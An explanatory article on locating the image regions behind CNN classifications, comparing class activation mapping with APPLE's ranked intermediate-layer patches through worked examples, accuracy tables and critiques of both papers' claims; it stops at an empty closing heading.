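# Locating the image regions behind a CNN classification: ranked patches from intermediate layers compared with class activation mapping

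## What does it mean to locate the region behind a classification?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a neural network, common in image processing, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To build an image classifier, engineers train a CNN on photographs that each carry one label, such as "polar bear". The trained network then gives each label a score for any new photograph. The labels do not include the bear's position in the picture, but researchers have found several ways to get a location from the network, because its calculations preserve the rough layout of the image until close to the end.

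*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation mapping (CAM), which draws a heatmap over the image. *Understanding Convolutional Networks with APPLE* (Konam, Quah and colleagues, 2018) presented APPLE, which ranks parts of the network's middle layers by importance and shows the piece of the image behind each of the top ones. People want such locations for two purposes. A network that learns to find objects from labels alone saves the expense of drawing boxes around them by hand. Someone who has to rely on a classifier may also want to know what in the image its answer was based on. These purposes can call for different regions of the same image.

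### How a CNN turns an image into class scores

VGG-16 is a convenient example because the CAM and APPLE experiments both used a VGG network. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) designed it to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. The 16 is the number of layers that have weights: 13 convolutional layers, then three fully connected ones. The input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with red, green and blue values for each pixel.

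A convolutional layer applies filters, which are small grids of weights. In VGG-16's first layer, each filter has a 3 × 3 grid for each of the three colours, 27 weights in all. The layer places the filter over a 3 × 3 square of pixels, multiplies each pixel value by the matching weight, and adds up the products and a constant. A function called ReLU then changes a negative sum to zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. The result is one activation. The layer moves the filter one pixel at a time and repeats the calculation across the whole image. The activations form a grid called a channel (or feature map), and each cell of the grid, called a position, corresponds to one area of the image. The first layer has 64 filters, so it produces 64 channels. Each filter in the second layer spans all 64 channels, and each filter in a later layer spans all the channels of the layer before it.

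Max pooling between some of the layers keeps only the largest activation in each 2 × 2 block, which halves the width and height of the grid. VGG-16 pools five times, once at the end of each group of layers below.

| Convolutional layers | Channels | Positions per channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 64 | 224 × 224 |
| 3–4 | 128 | 112 × 112 |
| 5–7 | 256 | 56 × 56 |
| 8–10 | 512 | 28 × 28 |
| 11–13 | 512 | 14 × 14 |

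The intermediate layers are roughly layers 3 to 10. When a method ranks "units" in these layers, a unit may be a single position in one channel or a whole channel. Layer 5 has 802,816 units if each position in each channel counts separately and 256 if each channel counts as one. The APPLE paper uses the word "neuron", which could refer to either.

The receptive field of a unit is the square of input pixels that can affect its activation. In the first layer, each position has a receptive field of 3 × 3 pixels. A position in the second layer depends on a 3 × 3 block of first-layer positions, which together cover 5 × 5 pixels, and a third such layer would increase this to 7 × 7. Pooling makes the receptive field grow faster in later layers, because neighbouring positions after pooling correspond to points twice as far apart in the image.

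Early layers respond to small, simple patterns because each unit draws on only a few pixels. A five-by-five-pixel area of a polar bear photograph may contain an edge or a patch of one colour, but is unlikely to contain a nose. Konam and colleagues cite earlier findings that the first layers learn detectors for strokes and for stripes of a given direction and width. Later layers draw on more pixels and build on the patterns that earlier layers detect. One way to study these later layers is to generate an image that maximises a chosen unit's activation. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) report that for higher layers such images can resemble a cup or a goose, but that many units yield nothing a person can interpret. Konam and colleagues analysed only layers 5 to 7, because patches from the first few layers were too small to label and those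 from the last few covered most of the image.

After its fifth pooling layer, VGG-16 holds 512 channels of 7 × 7 positions, or 25,088 numbers. The first fully connected layer computes 4,096 weighted sums of all 25,088, using about 103 million of the network's roughly 138 million weights. Each position has its own weights, so a pattern's location in the image still affects the result, but none of the 4,096 outputs corresponds to a particular place in the image. Zhou and colleagues accordingly describe CNNs as having the ability to localise in their convolutional layers and losing it in the fully connected ones.

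A fully connected layer can keep some spatial information if it is applied as a convolution to a larger image. Simonyan and Zisserman rewrote the first fully connected layer as a convolution with 7 × 7 filters, which performs the same calculation. On a 224-pixel image, each filter fits the 7 × 7 grid in exactly one place, so the output has a single position. On a larger image, the filters fit in more than one place, so the network produces a coarse grid of scores.

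The last fully connected layer outputs 1,000 class scores, one per label. A final softmax step converts them into probabilities. If *S<sub>c</sub>* is the score for class *c*, its probability is exp(*S<sub>c</sub>*) divided by the sum of exp(*S*) over all classes.

### The object and the evidence

Suppose VGG-16 correctly labels a photograph of a polar bear on snow. Locating the region behind this classification could mean outlining the bear or finding the pixels that produced the high score for "polar bear". Training raises the score of the right label regardless of which pixels raise it. If most bears in the training photographs stand on snow, then snow is useful evidence, and those pixels would include some of it and might well leave out the bear's hind legs. Mucsányi and colleagues call such a cue spurious, meaning that it accompanies the label in the data without causing it, like the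 highway behind a car.

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs* (2024) reports that one model correctly classified 97.62% of polar bear photographs with snow in the background and 70.91% of those with grass. That model is a vision transformer, a newer type of network that splits the image into small squares and passes information between all of them, so the figures do not carry over directly to VGG-16. The grass photographs may also have been harder to classify for other reasons.

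Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, separated object from background more carefully and tested 35 models, including CNNs. When they cut objects out of their photographs and set them on black, white or noise, accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 percentage points. When they instead erased the object and filled the hole with more background, six representative models still gave the right label for 13.3% of images on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Classification therefore depended mostly on the object, but the background also contributed.

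How much the background contributes to a classification varies with the network and the data. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, covered the object and checked whether the correct class still scored highest at one or more background positions of the final grid. For the three CNNs tested, it did in 24.6%, 28.7% and 34.7% of images. The contribution also varies widely in farm photographs. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) tested CNNs on mostly background patches from eight agricultural datasets. Accuracy fell on all eight, but on most the background still contributed to the predictions.

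For *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, deliberately chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier then predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light area at the bottom of the picture, regardless of what the animal looked like. A neat outline of the animal would locate the object perfectly but show none of the evidence behind the classification.

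The gap also limits what anyone can learn about objects from labels alone. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of ducks. Photographs of ducks show a lot of water and very little of the feet, so a patch of water may be a better sign of "duck" than a patch showing feet. If so, even a flawless map that scores each patch by the probability of "duck" given its contents will score water above feet, and any cut-off low enough to keep the feet will also keep the water. Choe and colleagues prove that, in general, a cut-off on such a map can recover the object exactly only if every part of the object is at least as strongly tied to the label as every part of the background. One remedy they propose is to add training images of the confusing background without the object, which for polar bears would mean photographs of empty snow.

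The second question is about faithfulness, the degree to which the network's output depended on the marked region. Tests of faithfulness have to involve the network itself, for instance by removing the marked pixels and measuring the class score again. Inspecting the map by eye is not enough. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers on CAM-style methods, warn that a sharp map can be unfaithful and that a faithful one can reveal an unwanted shortcut. Comparing the map with the object's true outline doesn't test faithfulness either. Mucsányi and colleagues observe that the correct answer in such a comparison depends on the image and the label but not on the model, so it would be the same for two networks that rely on quite different pixels.

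The APPLE paper conflates whether a patch lies on the object with whether it contributed to the classification. Konam and colleagues found that 93% of their patches landed on the object and took this to indicate that the patches were "contributing highly to the classification". This inference assumes that the network used the object, which is in doubt.

### Measuring a location

Weakly supervised localisation is finding where an object is with a model trained only on image labels, never on boxes or outlines. Some methods output a heatmap, which assigns a number to every position in a grid. Software stretches the grid to the size of the image and colours it in. Getting a box from a heatmap requires choosing a cut-off value. Other methods output patches, which are pieces of the input image, usually rectangles, with no gradation inside them. These methods normally output several patches, which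 may overlap.

Konam and colleagues scored their patches by the share of selected patches that contain at least one pixel of the object. They call this measure "object localization", but "patch hit rate" is a better name. If 14 of 15 patches contain part of the bear, the rate is 0.93. The rate doesn't measure how much background the patches include or how much of the bear they miss.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box around a bear is 100 pixels wide and 80 high, an area of 8,000. A method predicts a box of the same size, but 20 pixels too far right and 20 too low. The boxes share a rectangle of 80 by 60, or 4,800 pixels, and together they cover 8,000 + 8,000 − 4,800 = 11,200. The IoU is 4,800 / 11,200, about 0.43.

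This prediction fails the usual criterion, an IoU of at least 0.5, although most people would say it had found the bear. Correcting the vertical error would raise the shared area to 6,400 and the IoU to 0.67, so the prediction would pass. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) points out that, with this cut-off, an IoU of 49.9% and one of 1% both score zero.

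A patch can be a hit and still have a low IoU. For the same bear, a patch covering the entire image is a hit with an IoU of 8,000 / 50,176, or 0.16. A 20 × 20 patch on the bear's nose is also a hit, with an IoU of 0.05.

### The two methods and the claims for patch ranking

Class activation mapping (CAM) multiplies each channel of the last convolutional layer by the classifier's weight for a chosen class and adds the results into one heatmap. The original version needs a network that ends in global average pooling (GAP), which replaces each channel with its average over all positions. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed the fully connected layers from a VGG network and trained the altered version further.

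Patch ranking scores the units in intermediate layers by a measure of importance, such as the sum of their activations, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. It then assigns each of these units an image patch. APPLE finds the patch with a deconvnet, which runs the network's operations in reverse to project the unit's activation back to pixels.

CAM is class-specific, so the region it marks changes with the class. In one photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues obtained the round upper part for "dome" and the flat lower part for "palace". A sum of activations does not depend on the class.

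Konam and colleagues claim two advantages for ranked patches over CAM. The first is that the patch outlines together enclose the whole object, "always more of the object than CAM does". Larger or more numerous boxes will cover more of almost any object, so this claim means little without also measuring how much background they include, which the patch hit rate does not do. The second is that CAM requires changes to the network, while APPLE runs on the unmodified network. That was true of CAM as Zhou and colleagues first applied it to VGG, but in general it depends on the network's final layers and on whether the heatmap weights must come from the classifier's last layer.

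## How does class activation mapping work, and what did it first require of the network?

CAM divides a class score among the positions of the last convolutional layer. Whether this is possible depends on the layers that follow, and the fully connected layers at the end of VGG-16 prevent it.

Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, had already proposed a simpler ending, but they did so to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits its training images so closely that it does worse on new ones. Their last convolutional layer had one channel per class, and after GAP each channel's average served directly as the class score. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this network misclassified 10.41% of test images, compared with 11.59% when a fully connected layer replaced GAP. Lin and colleagues also pointed out that each channel could be read as a map of confidence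 in its class.

Zhou and colleagues kept global average pooling (GAP) but added one layer of weights after it, so the network no longer needed one channel for each class. A channel that responds to fur can then contribute to the scores for both "bear" and "dog", with a different weight for each.

### From the class score to the map

Let *f<sub>k</sub>*(*x*, *y*) be the activation of channel *k* at position (*x*, *y*) in the last convolutional layer. The network first adds up each channel:

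*F<sub>k</sub>* = Σ<sub>x,y</sub> *f<sub>k</sub>*(*x*, *y*)

GAP would also divide this sum by the number of positions, but Zhou and colleagues leave the division out of their formula. Each class *c* has one weight per channel, *w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>*, and the class score is the weighted sum of the channel totals:

*S<sub>c</sub>* = Σ<sub>k</sub> *w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>* *F<sub>k</sub>*

A classifier normally adds a constant for each class as well, called a bias. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it made little or no difference to accuracy. Putting the first formula into the second gives:

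*S<sub>c</sub>* = Σ<sub>k</sub> *w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>* Σ<sub>x,y</sub> *f<sub>k</sub>*(*x*, *y*) = Σ<sub>x,y</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> *w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>* *f<sub>k</sub>*(*x*, *y*)

The last step only changes the order of addition. It is valid because a channel's weight is the same at every position. The inner sum on the right is the class activation map:

*M<sub>c</sub>*(*x*, *y*) = Σ<sub>k</sub> *w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>* *f<sub>k</sub>*(*x*, *y*)

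The values in the map add up to the class score, so each value is the contribution of its position. A contribution can be negative.

Suppose the last layer has only two channels, each with a 2 × 2 grid. Channel 1 has an activation of 5 at the top left and 0 elsewhere. Channel 2 has an activation of 3 in both bottom cells. The weights for "bear" are 1 and 0.5, and those for "dog" are −0.5 and 1.

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | "Bear" map | "Dog" map |
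|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 5 | 0 | 5 | −2.5 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 8 | 3.5 |

The network weights the channel totals and adds them, giving 1 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 for "bear" and −0.5 × 5 + 1 × 6 = 3.5 for "dog". Softmax turns these scores into a probability of 98.9% for "bear". CAM applies the weights at each position before summing over the positions, which gives the same two scores. The "bear" map peaks at the top left, where the "dog" map is negative, because the two maps apply different weights to the same activations.

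If the network took true averages, the maps' contribution to the score would be a quarter as large, and the scores would be 2 and 0.875, but the shape of the maps would not change. Choe and colleagues keep the division by the number of positions in their version of the derivation. Karjauv also keeps the bias by applying the whole classifier at each position, so the average of the results over all positions is exactly the class score.

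### Why the ending of the network matters

The derivation works only if the class score is computed from the last convolutional layer using nothing but addition and multiplication by fixed weights. A single ReLU in between breaks it. Suppose the network computed *F*<sub>1</sub> − *F*<sub>2</sub>, changed a negative result to zero, and used that as the score. In the example, 5 − 6 = −1, so the score would be 0. If the two bottom cells were empty, the score would be 5. The top-left cell therefore adds 5 or nothing, depending on the other cells, so there is no fixed amount to write in its place on the map. VGG-16 applies ReLU to 4,096 numbers after each of its first two fully connected layers.

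The score can also be divided up by position without GAP. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, prove this for networks where one fully connected layer takes in all the activations directly. Each position in each channel then has its own weight, and the map has to multiply each activation by the matching weight. With GAP, one weight per channel is enough, as in the CAM formula. For a layer of 1,024 channels with 14 × 14 positions, that means 1,024 weights per class instead of 200,704.

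The split is exact for positions in the last layer, but not for pixels. Choe and colleagues describe each position as a small classifier applied to the part of the image in its receptive field, and these fields overlap heavily. In the VGG network that Zhou and colleagues altered for CAM, each cell of the map corresponds to 16 × 16 image pixels, but its receptive field is 228 pixels wide, slightly wider than the whole image. A high value drawn over a bear's ear may therefore depend partly on pixels well outside the ear.

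Two networks can also give identical probabilities for every image but have different maps. Oh and Noh (2025) point out in *Beyond Softmax* that adding the same constant to one channel's weights for every class raises all class scores equally, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. In the example, adding 2 to both weights of channel 2 raises the scores to 20 and 15.5. The difference is still 4.5, so the probability of "bear" is still 98.9%. But the "bear" map now has 7.5 in each bottom cell and 5 at the top left, so its peak has moved.

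It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Oh and Noh trained a second set of classifier weights on a separate yes-or-no question for each class, which removes this freedom. They used the new weights to draw maps for each image's true class and tested the resulting boxes on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The share of correct boxes rose from 60.80% to 62.68% for ResNet-50, a newer CNN, but only from 59.54% to 59.57% for VGG-16.

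### From the map to a box

To compare a map with a box that a person has drawn, Zhou and colleagues turned it into a box of its own:

1. Stretch the map for the chosen class to the size of the image.
2. Keep the pixels whose value is above 20% of the map's maximum.
3. Find the largest connected group of these pixels.
4. Draw the smallest rectangle that contains the group.

The cut-off in the second step has a large effect. The maximum of the "bear" map is 5, so a 20% cut-off is 1. It keeps the top-left cell and both bottom cells, and the smallest rectangle around them is the whole grid, including the top-right cell with its value of 0. A 50% cut-off is 2.5, which keeps only the top-left cell and gives a box a quarter of the size. In the "dog" map the same two percentages give cut-offs of 0.6 and 1.5, and both keep just the bottom row. (These boxes ignore the smoothing that comes from stretching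 the map.)

The result also depends on how the values are scaled. Choe and colleagues mostly rescale each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1. In the "dog" map, the top-left cell is then 0, the top-right 0.45 and the bottom cells 1. A cut-off of 0.2 now also keeps the top-right cell, so the box grows from the bottom row to the whole grid.

One very strong activation can shrink the box, because the cut-off is a share of the maximum. If the top-left activation were 10 instead of 5, the 20% cut-off for "bear" would be 2, and the bottom cells would drop out even though their values had not changed. *LID 2020* (2020), a report on a competition for learning from imperfect labels, describes a team from Seoul National University that identified this as one reason why CAM often marks only part of an object. The team replaced the maximum with a percentile of the map's values.

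No single cut-off suits every image. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) describes a CAM-style method for radar images. In one example, a cut-off at 45% of the maximum fitted the target well, while 30% included too much background and higher values excluded part of the target. Different cut-offs worked best on other images. Choe and colleagues found that the best value also varied greatly between datasets and networks. Choosing a good cut-off requires some images with known object positions, which weakly supervised localisation is supposed to do without.

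### What Zhou and colleagues changed in the networks

The 2015 experiments used three networks. AlexNet, an older CNN with five convolutional layers, and VGGnet both ended in several fully connected layers, so CAM could not run on them as they were. GoogLeNet already ended in GAP, but its last grid had only 7 × 7 positions. Zhou and colleagues cut each network off at an earlier point:

| Network | Last layer kept | Grid of the map |
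|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Fifth convolutional layer | 13 × 13 |
| VGGnet | Last convolutional layer, before the final pooling | 14 × 14 |
| GoogLeNet | The block named "inception4e" | 14 × 14 |

After the cut, Zhou and colleagues added a convolutional layer with 1,024 filters of size 3 × 3, then GAP, then a single layer of class weights followed by softmax. The new layers started without useful weights, so the team fine-tuned the networks (continued training from the existing weights) on 1.3 million labelled images. Training from scratch gave similar results.

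Removing VGGnet's fully connected layers eliminates about 90% of its parameters, according to the 2016 version of Zhou and colleagues' paper. The new convolutional layer and class weights add back fewer than 6 million of the roughly 124 million removed.

The cuts were partly meant to give the map a finer grid. On a 224-pixel image, each cell is 32 pixels wide in a 7 × 7 map and 16 pixels wide in a 14 × 14 map. An object 40 pixels across would span only one or two cells of the coarser map, and a box around it could easily be wrong by half its width. Stretching the map to the size of the image smooths it but adds no detail.

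Yu, Koltun and Funkhouser (2017), in *Dilated Residual Networks*, objected that even 14 × 14 was quite small, and that modifying the network had harmed classification. They built networks that skip two of the usual halvings of the grid, and spread the weights of later filters further apart to keep the receptive fields from shrinking. This gives a 28 × 28 map with cells 8 pixels wide. A 50-layer network of this kind misclassified 22.94% of test images, compared with 24.01% for its ordinary counterpart, so a finer map need not reduce accuracy. But the design has to be in place before training starts, so it can't be used to examine a network that has already been trained without it.

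### The cost in classification accuracy

The changes made all three networks worse at classifying images. Top-1 error is the share of images whose highest-scoring class is wrong.

| Network | Top-1 error, original | Top-1 error, altered for CAM |
|---|---|---|
| VGGnet | 31.2% | 33.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9% | 35.0% |
| AlexNet | 42.6% | 51.1% |
| AlexNet, with two more convolutional layers | 42.6% | 44.9% |

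AlexNet lost the most accuracy, and Zhou and colleagues added two convolutional layers before GAP to compensate. They report a "small performance drop of 1-2%" in most cases, but this understates the increases in top-1 error, which range from 2.2 to 8.5 percentage points. The figure is closer for top-5 error, which counts an image as wrong only if the correct class is not among the five highest-scoring ones. Top-5 error rose by 0.8 points for VGGnet, 1.9 for GoogLeNet and 1.4 for the extended AlexNet, but by 6.8 for AlexNet without the extra layers.

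The map from the altered VGGnet shows how much each image region contributed to that network's score. It does not explain the original network's answers, because fine-tuning changed the weights and the two networks disagree on at least some images.

### How well the boxes fitted in 2015

Zhou and colleagues tested their boxes under the rules of an annual competition, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Each guess consists of a class and a box. It is correct only if the class is right and the box has an IoU above 0.5 with a true box for an object of that class. Top-1 localisation error allows one guess per image, and top-5 allows five.

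Their baseline, usually called backpropagation after the procedure it uses, came from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman's *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). It works on an unmodified network and measures each pixel's importance by how much the class score would change, up or down, if that pixel changed slightly. The importance values are too scattered to draw a box around directly, so Simonyan and colleagues used the top 5% of pixels as a sample of the object's colours and the bottom 30% as a sample of the background's. A segmentation program then used these samples to divide the whole image by colour, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of the object.

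The table gives localisation error on the competition's validation images. CAM ran on the altered networks and backpropagation on the originals.

| Network | Backpropagation, top-1 | CAM, top-1 | Backpropagation, top-5 | CAM, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGnet | 61.12% | 57.20% | 51.46% | 45.14% |
| GoogLeNet | 61.31% | 56.40% | 50.55% | 43.00% |
| AlexNet | 65.17% | 67.19% | 52.64% | 52.16% |
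| AlexNet, with two more convolutional layers | 65.17% | 63.75% | 52.64% | 49.53% |

CAM did better in most of these comparisons. But AlexNet without the extra layers had a top-1 error 2 points higher with CAM, so Zhou and colleagues' statement that their GAP networks outperform all the baselines is wrong for that network.

This is probably because altering the network made classification worse, rather than because the boxes were poor. The altered AlexNet named the right class for 48.9% of images and got both class and box right for 32.8%, so about 67% of its correctly classified images had an acceptable box, compared with about 61% for backpropagation on the original AlexNet. For VGGnet, the shares are 64% with CAM and 57% with backpropagation. These shares are only a rough guide, since a weaker classifier may succeed mainly on easy images, in which the object is also easier to find.

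Most of the comparisons change both the network and the method of drawing the map. GoogLeNet allows a cleaner comparison because CAM also runs on the original version. On that version, CAM's top-1 localisation error was 60.09%, only 1.2 points lower than backpropagation's. The altered GoogLeNet lowered the error by another 3.7 points, even though it was worse at classification. Zhou and colleagues attribute this improvement to the finer grid, which is plausible, but the altered network also had some layers removed, a new one added and further training.

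Choe and colleagues later compared the two kinds of map on identical networks, using object outlines instead of boxes. They measured average precision, which covers all possible cut-offs and is higher when object pixels rank above background pixels. Averaged over three networks, CAM scored 60.5 out of 100 and plain backpropagation 54.8. This supports the view that CAM itself locates objects better, apart from any effect of changing the network.

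#### Comparison with training on boxes

In their abstract, Zhou and colleagues report a top-5 localisation error of 37.1% on the competition's test images, which they call "remarkably close" to the 34.2% of an AlexNet trained with bounding boxes. The comparison favours CAM in two ways.

The 37.1% error comes from the altered GoogLeNet, a much better classifier than AlexNet. A GoogLeNet trained with boxes had an error of 26.7%, so the gap between networks with the same basic design was more than 10 points.

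Second, the standard procedure of submitting one box for each of the top five classes gave 42.9%. Zhou and colleagues reached 37.1% by instead submitting a tight box and a loose box for each of the two highest-scoring classes, and one loose box for the third. They kept this scheme because it improved results on the validation images, which they measured against known boxes. So although the network was trained without boxes, the 37.1% is not quite a result from labels alone.

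#### Average pooling and maximum pooling

Earlier work on finding objects from labels had used the maximum of each channel instead of its average. In the two-channel example, the maximum of channel 2 is 3, and it would still be 3 if one of the bottom cells were empty. Training with maximum pooling therefore does little to make a network respond to more than one part of an object. With averaging, every additional position that responds raises the score, which Zhou and colleagues argue should encourage maps that cover more of the object.

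They tested this by training the altered GoogLeNet with average pooling and with max pooling. Top-1 localisation error was 56.40% and 57.78% respectively, and top-5 error was 43.00% and 45.26%. The results fit the argument, but the effect is small, and part of it could be due to classification error, which was also 0.6 to 0.7 points lower with average pooling.

#### Bird species

The linear classifier that CAM needs after GAP can be trained separately from the rest of the network. Zhou and colleagues kept the altered GoogLeNet fixed and trained a new linear classifier on its pooled channels to recognise 200 species of birds. They drew the maps with the new classifier's weights. The boxes derived from these maps reached an IoU of 0.5 in 41.0% of images, compared with 5.5% by chance.

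Zhou and colleagues raised classification accuracy from 63.0% on whole photographs to 67.8% by cropping both training and test images to the CAM boxes. Cropping to boxes drawn by people raised it to 70.5%. The CAM boxes therefore provided nearly two thirds of that gain, although more than half of them failed the usual test for a correct location.

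## How are units in the intermediate layers scored and ranked?

CAM takes each channel's weight from the classifier, but a channel in VGG-16's seventh layer has no such weight. Its activations pass through six more convolutional layers and three fully connected ones before reaching the class score, with a ReLU after every layer but the last. Patch ranking therefore needs another measure of how much a unit matters. APPLE uses either the unit's own activations or the weights that the next layer applies to them.

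### The APPLE procedure

Sandeep Konam first described APPLE in a master's thesis on robots, *Vision-Based Navigation and Deep-Learning Explanation for Autonomy* (Konam, 2017). One example is a drone that stops whenever its classifier reports a person. The drone's user may want to know whether the classifier responded to the person or to something else in the scene.

For a photograph of a polar bear, APPLE works as follows:

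1. Run the photograph through VGG-16 and record the activations. Continue only if the network labels it "polar bear".
2. Score every unit in the chosen intermediate layers with one of four measures.
3. Rank the units within each layer and keep the top five.
4. Use a deconvnet to find the image patch for each of these units.
5. Label each patch with a second classifier, and sort the patches by that classifier's confidence.

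Konam ranked units in layers 3 to 9, which gave 35 patches per photograph. In 2018, Konam and colleagues narrowed the range to layers 5 to 7, which gave 15. Each layer supplies five patches, regardless of how many important units it contains.

The second classifier is a support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of classifier than a CNN. To train it, Konam and colleagues cropped about 80 pictures of each of five polar bear features (eyes, ears, nose, fur and paws) and about 80 of background, which they labelled "none". They needed separate classifiers for dogs and for people.

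This classifier receives only the patch's pixels and nothing from inside VGG-16. The label "nose" therefore describes what the patch contains, while the unit that the patch came from may respond to any dark spot on a light background. The final sorting puts the patch with the most confident label at the top, even if another patch came from a higher-scoring unit.

### The four measures

A unit has activations *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a<sub>N</sub>*, with mean *ā*, and the next layer applies weights *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w<sub>n</sub>*, with mean *w̄*, to them. The last column gives Konam's reasons for the four measures.

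| Measure | Formula | Why a high value might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Activation sum | Σ *a<sub>i</sub>* | A strong signal may have a large effect on later layers |
| Activation variance | (1/*N*) Σ (*a<sub>i</sub>* − *ā*)² | The unit may be detecting a change in intensity, such as an edge |
| Weight sum | Σ *w<sub>j</sub>* | The next layer gives the signal a large weight |
| Weight variance | (1/*n*) Σ (*w<sub>j</sub>* − *w̄*)² | The unit may be detecting a change in intensity |

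The sum and the variance can rank units quite differently. A 3 × 3 grid of weights with −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right responds to vertical edges. Its sum is 0 and its variance is 0.67. A 3 × 3 grid in which every weight is 0.5 has a sum of 4.5 and a variance of 0.

The reason given for using weight variance is doubtful, because these are outgoing weights. An edge-like grid in layer 6 means that layer 6 detects edges in the output of a layer 5 channel, not that the channel itself detects edges in the photograph. The channel's incoming weights would be more informative about what it detects.

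The weight sum also keeps the sign of each weight. A channel with large negative weights can have a strong effect by suppressing units in the next layer, but the weight sum would rank it near the bottom.

Each channel in layer 5 has a 3 × 3 grid of weights in each of layer 6's 256 filters, or 2,304 outgoing weights. Both versions of the formulas add up a single grid, but they don't specify which of the 256 grids to use or how to combine them. Adding all the weights together would let many positive and negative ones cancel out.

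Another difference is that Konam's formula uses the activations before ReLU, while the 2018 formula uses them after it. If a channel's values before ReLU are 5 at one position and −2 at three others, its sum is −1 in Konam's formula and 5 in the 2018 formula, which could easily move it from the bottom of a ranking to the top.

### A position or a whole channel?

In the thesis, each "neuron" outputs a whole matrix, and the activation sum is the total of all its entries. That description fits a channel in a CNN, but Konam also gives each neuron coordinates (*x*, *y*), which would normally identify a position. The 2018 paper treats a neuron as a position, at one row and column of a channel, and adds up the activations in a small window around it. In VGG-16, the window would presumably be 3 × 3, the size of the filters.

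The difference affects which units rank highest. In the two-channel example from the explanation of CAM, channel 1 has a single activation of 5, and channel 2 has two activations of 3. If the units are whole channels, channel 2 ranks first with a total of 6, compared with 5 for channel 1. If each position is scored alone, without a window, the position in channel 1 ranks first with 5, compared with 3 for each position in channel 2.

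In layer 5, a whole-channel sum covers 3,136 positions, so it favours patterns that recur across the photograph, such as fur or snow texture. A channel that responds only to the bear's nose would need very strong activations to rank as high.

Scoring positions by their windows can also fill a layer's ranking with nearly identical patches. If a channel has one isolated activation of 5, that activation lies in the windows of nine positions, so all nine score 5, and five of them could take all five places in the ranking. In one of Konam's examples, most of the patches in the first two rows show the bear's nose. Overlapping windows might be responsible, but several channels could also have responded to the nose.

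### How the weight measures depend on the image

A trained network's weights are the same for every image, so a unit with large weights might be inactive for a particular image. Konam recognised this and ranked only units with an activation above zero. The weight measures do not otherwise depend on the image.

The 2018 formulas weaken the condition to "at least zero". They use activations after ReLU, which are never negative, so every unit qualifies. Taken literally, the weight sum and the weight variance would select the same units for every photograph, whether of a polar bear or a dog, because Konam and colleagues used the same pretrained network for both. The "at least" may be a misprint, since the thesis has the stricter condition.

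The stricter condition still links a unit only weakly to the image, because an activation of 0.01 meets it just as an activation of 50 does. If the unit is a whole channel, a single active position among thousands might be enough, since the thesis does not define what it means for a matrix to be above zero.

If the unit is a position, the weight measures cannot distinguish between active positions in the same channel, because those positions share the same weights and so get the same score. The top five would all come from the highest-scoring channel, and the location of their patches in the photograph would depend on how the software breaks ties.

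### None of the four measures uses the class

The two-channel example lets us compare APPLE's measures with each channel's exact contribution to a class score. APPLE is meant for earlier layers, but the true contributions are this easy to calculate only in the last layer. The table treats each channel as one unit and combines its weights for "bear" and "dog".

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Ranked first |
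|---|---|---|---|
| Activation sum | 5 | 6 | Channel 2 |
| Activation variance | 4.69 | 2.25 | Channel 1 |
| Weight sum | 0.5 | 1.5 | Channel 2 |
| Weight variance | 0.56 | 0.06 | Channel 1 |
| Contribution to "bear" | 5 | 3 | Channel 1 |
| Contribution to "dog" | −2.5 | 6 | Channel 2 |

The activation sum ranks channel 2 first for both "bear" and "dog", although channel 1 contributes more to "bear". The two variances rank the channels correctly for "bear" but incorrectly for "dog". No fixed ranking can be right for both classes, because the order of the channels' contributions differs between them.

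This matters less when the photograph contains one large object and the network has named it correctly, because many of the strong activations will come from that object. But if a polar bear and a dog appear together, APPLE selects the same units whichever animal the network names. The labels might not reveal the problem, because the classifiers for bears and dogs use the same five body parts. A patch on the dog's face could appear in the explanation of "polar bear" with the label "nose".

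Activations and weights are also unreliable on their own because both can change without affecting the network's output. Suppose an engineer multiplies all the incoming weights of channel 1, and its constant, by 10, and divides its outgoing weights by 10. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the channel's activation rises from 5 to 50. Its weight for "bear" falls from 1 to 0.1, so its contribution is still 5. The network gives the same answers as before for every image, but channel 1 now has the higher activation sum, 50 to 6.

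The same change is possible in any of VGG-16's convolutional layers. Activation size therefore depends partly on a choice of scale that doesn't affect the network's behaviour. CAM avoids this problem by using the product of activation and weight.

### How well do these scores predict the effect of removing a channel?

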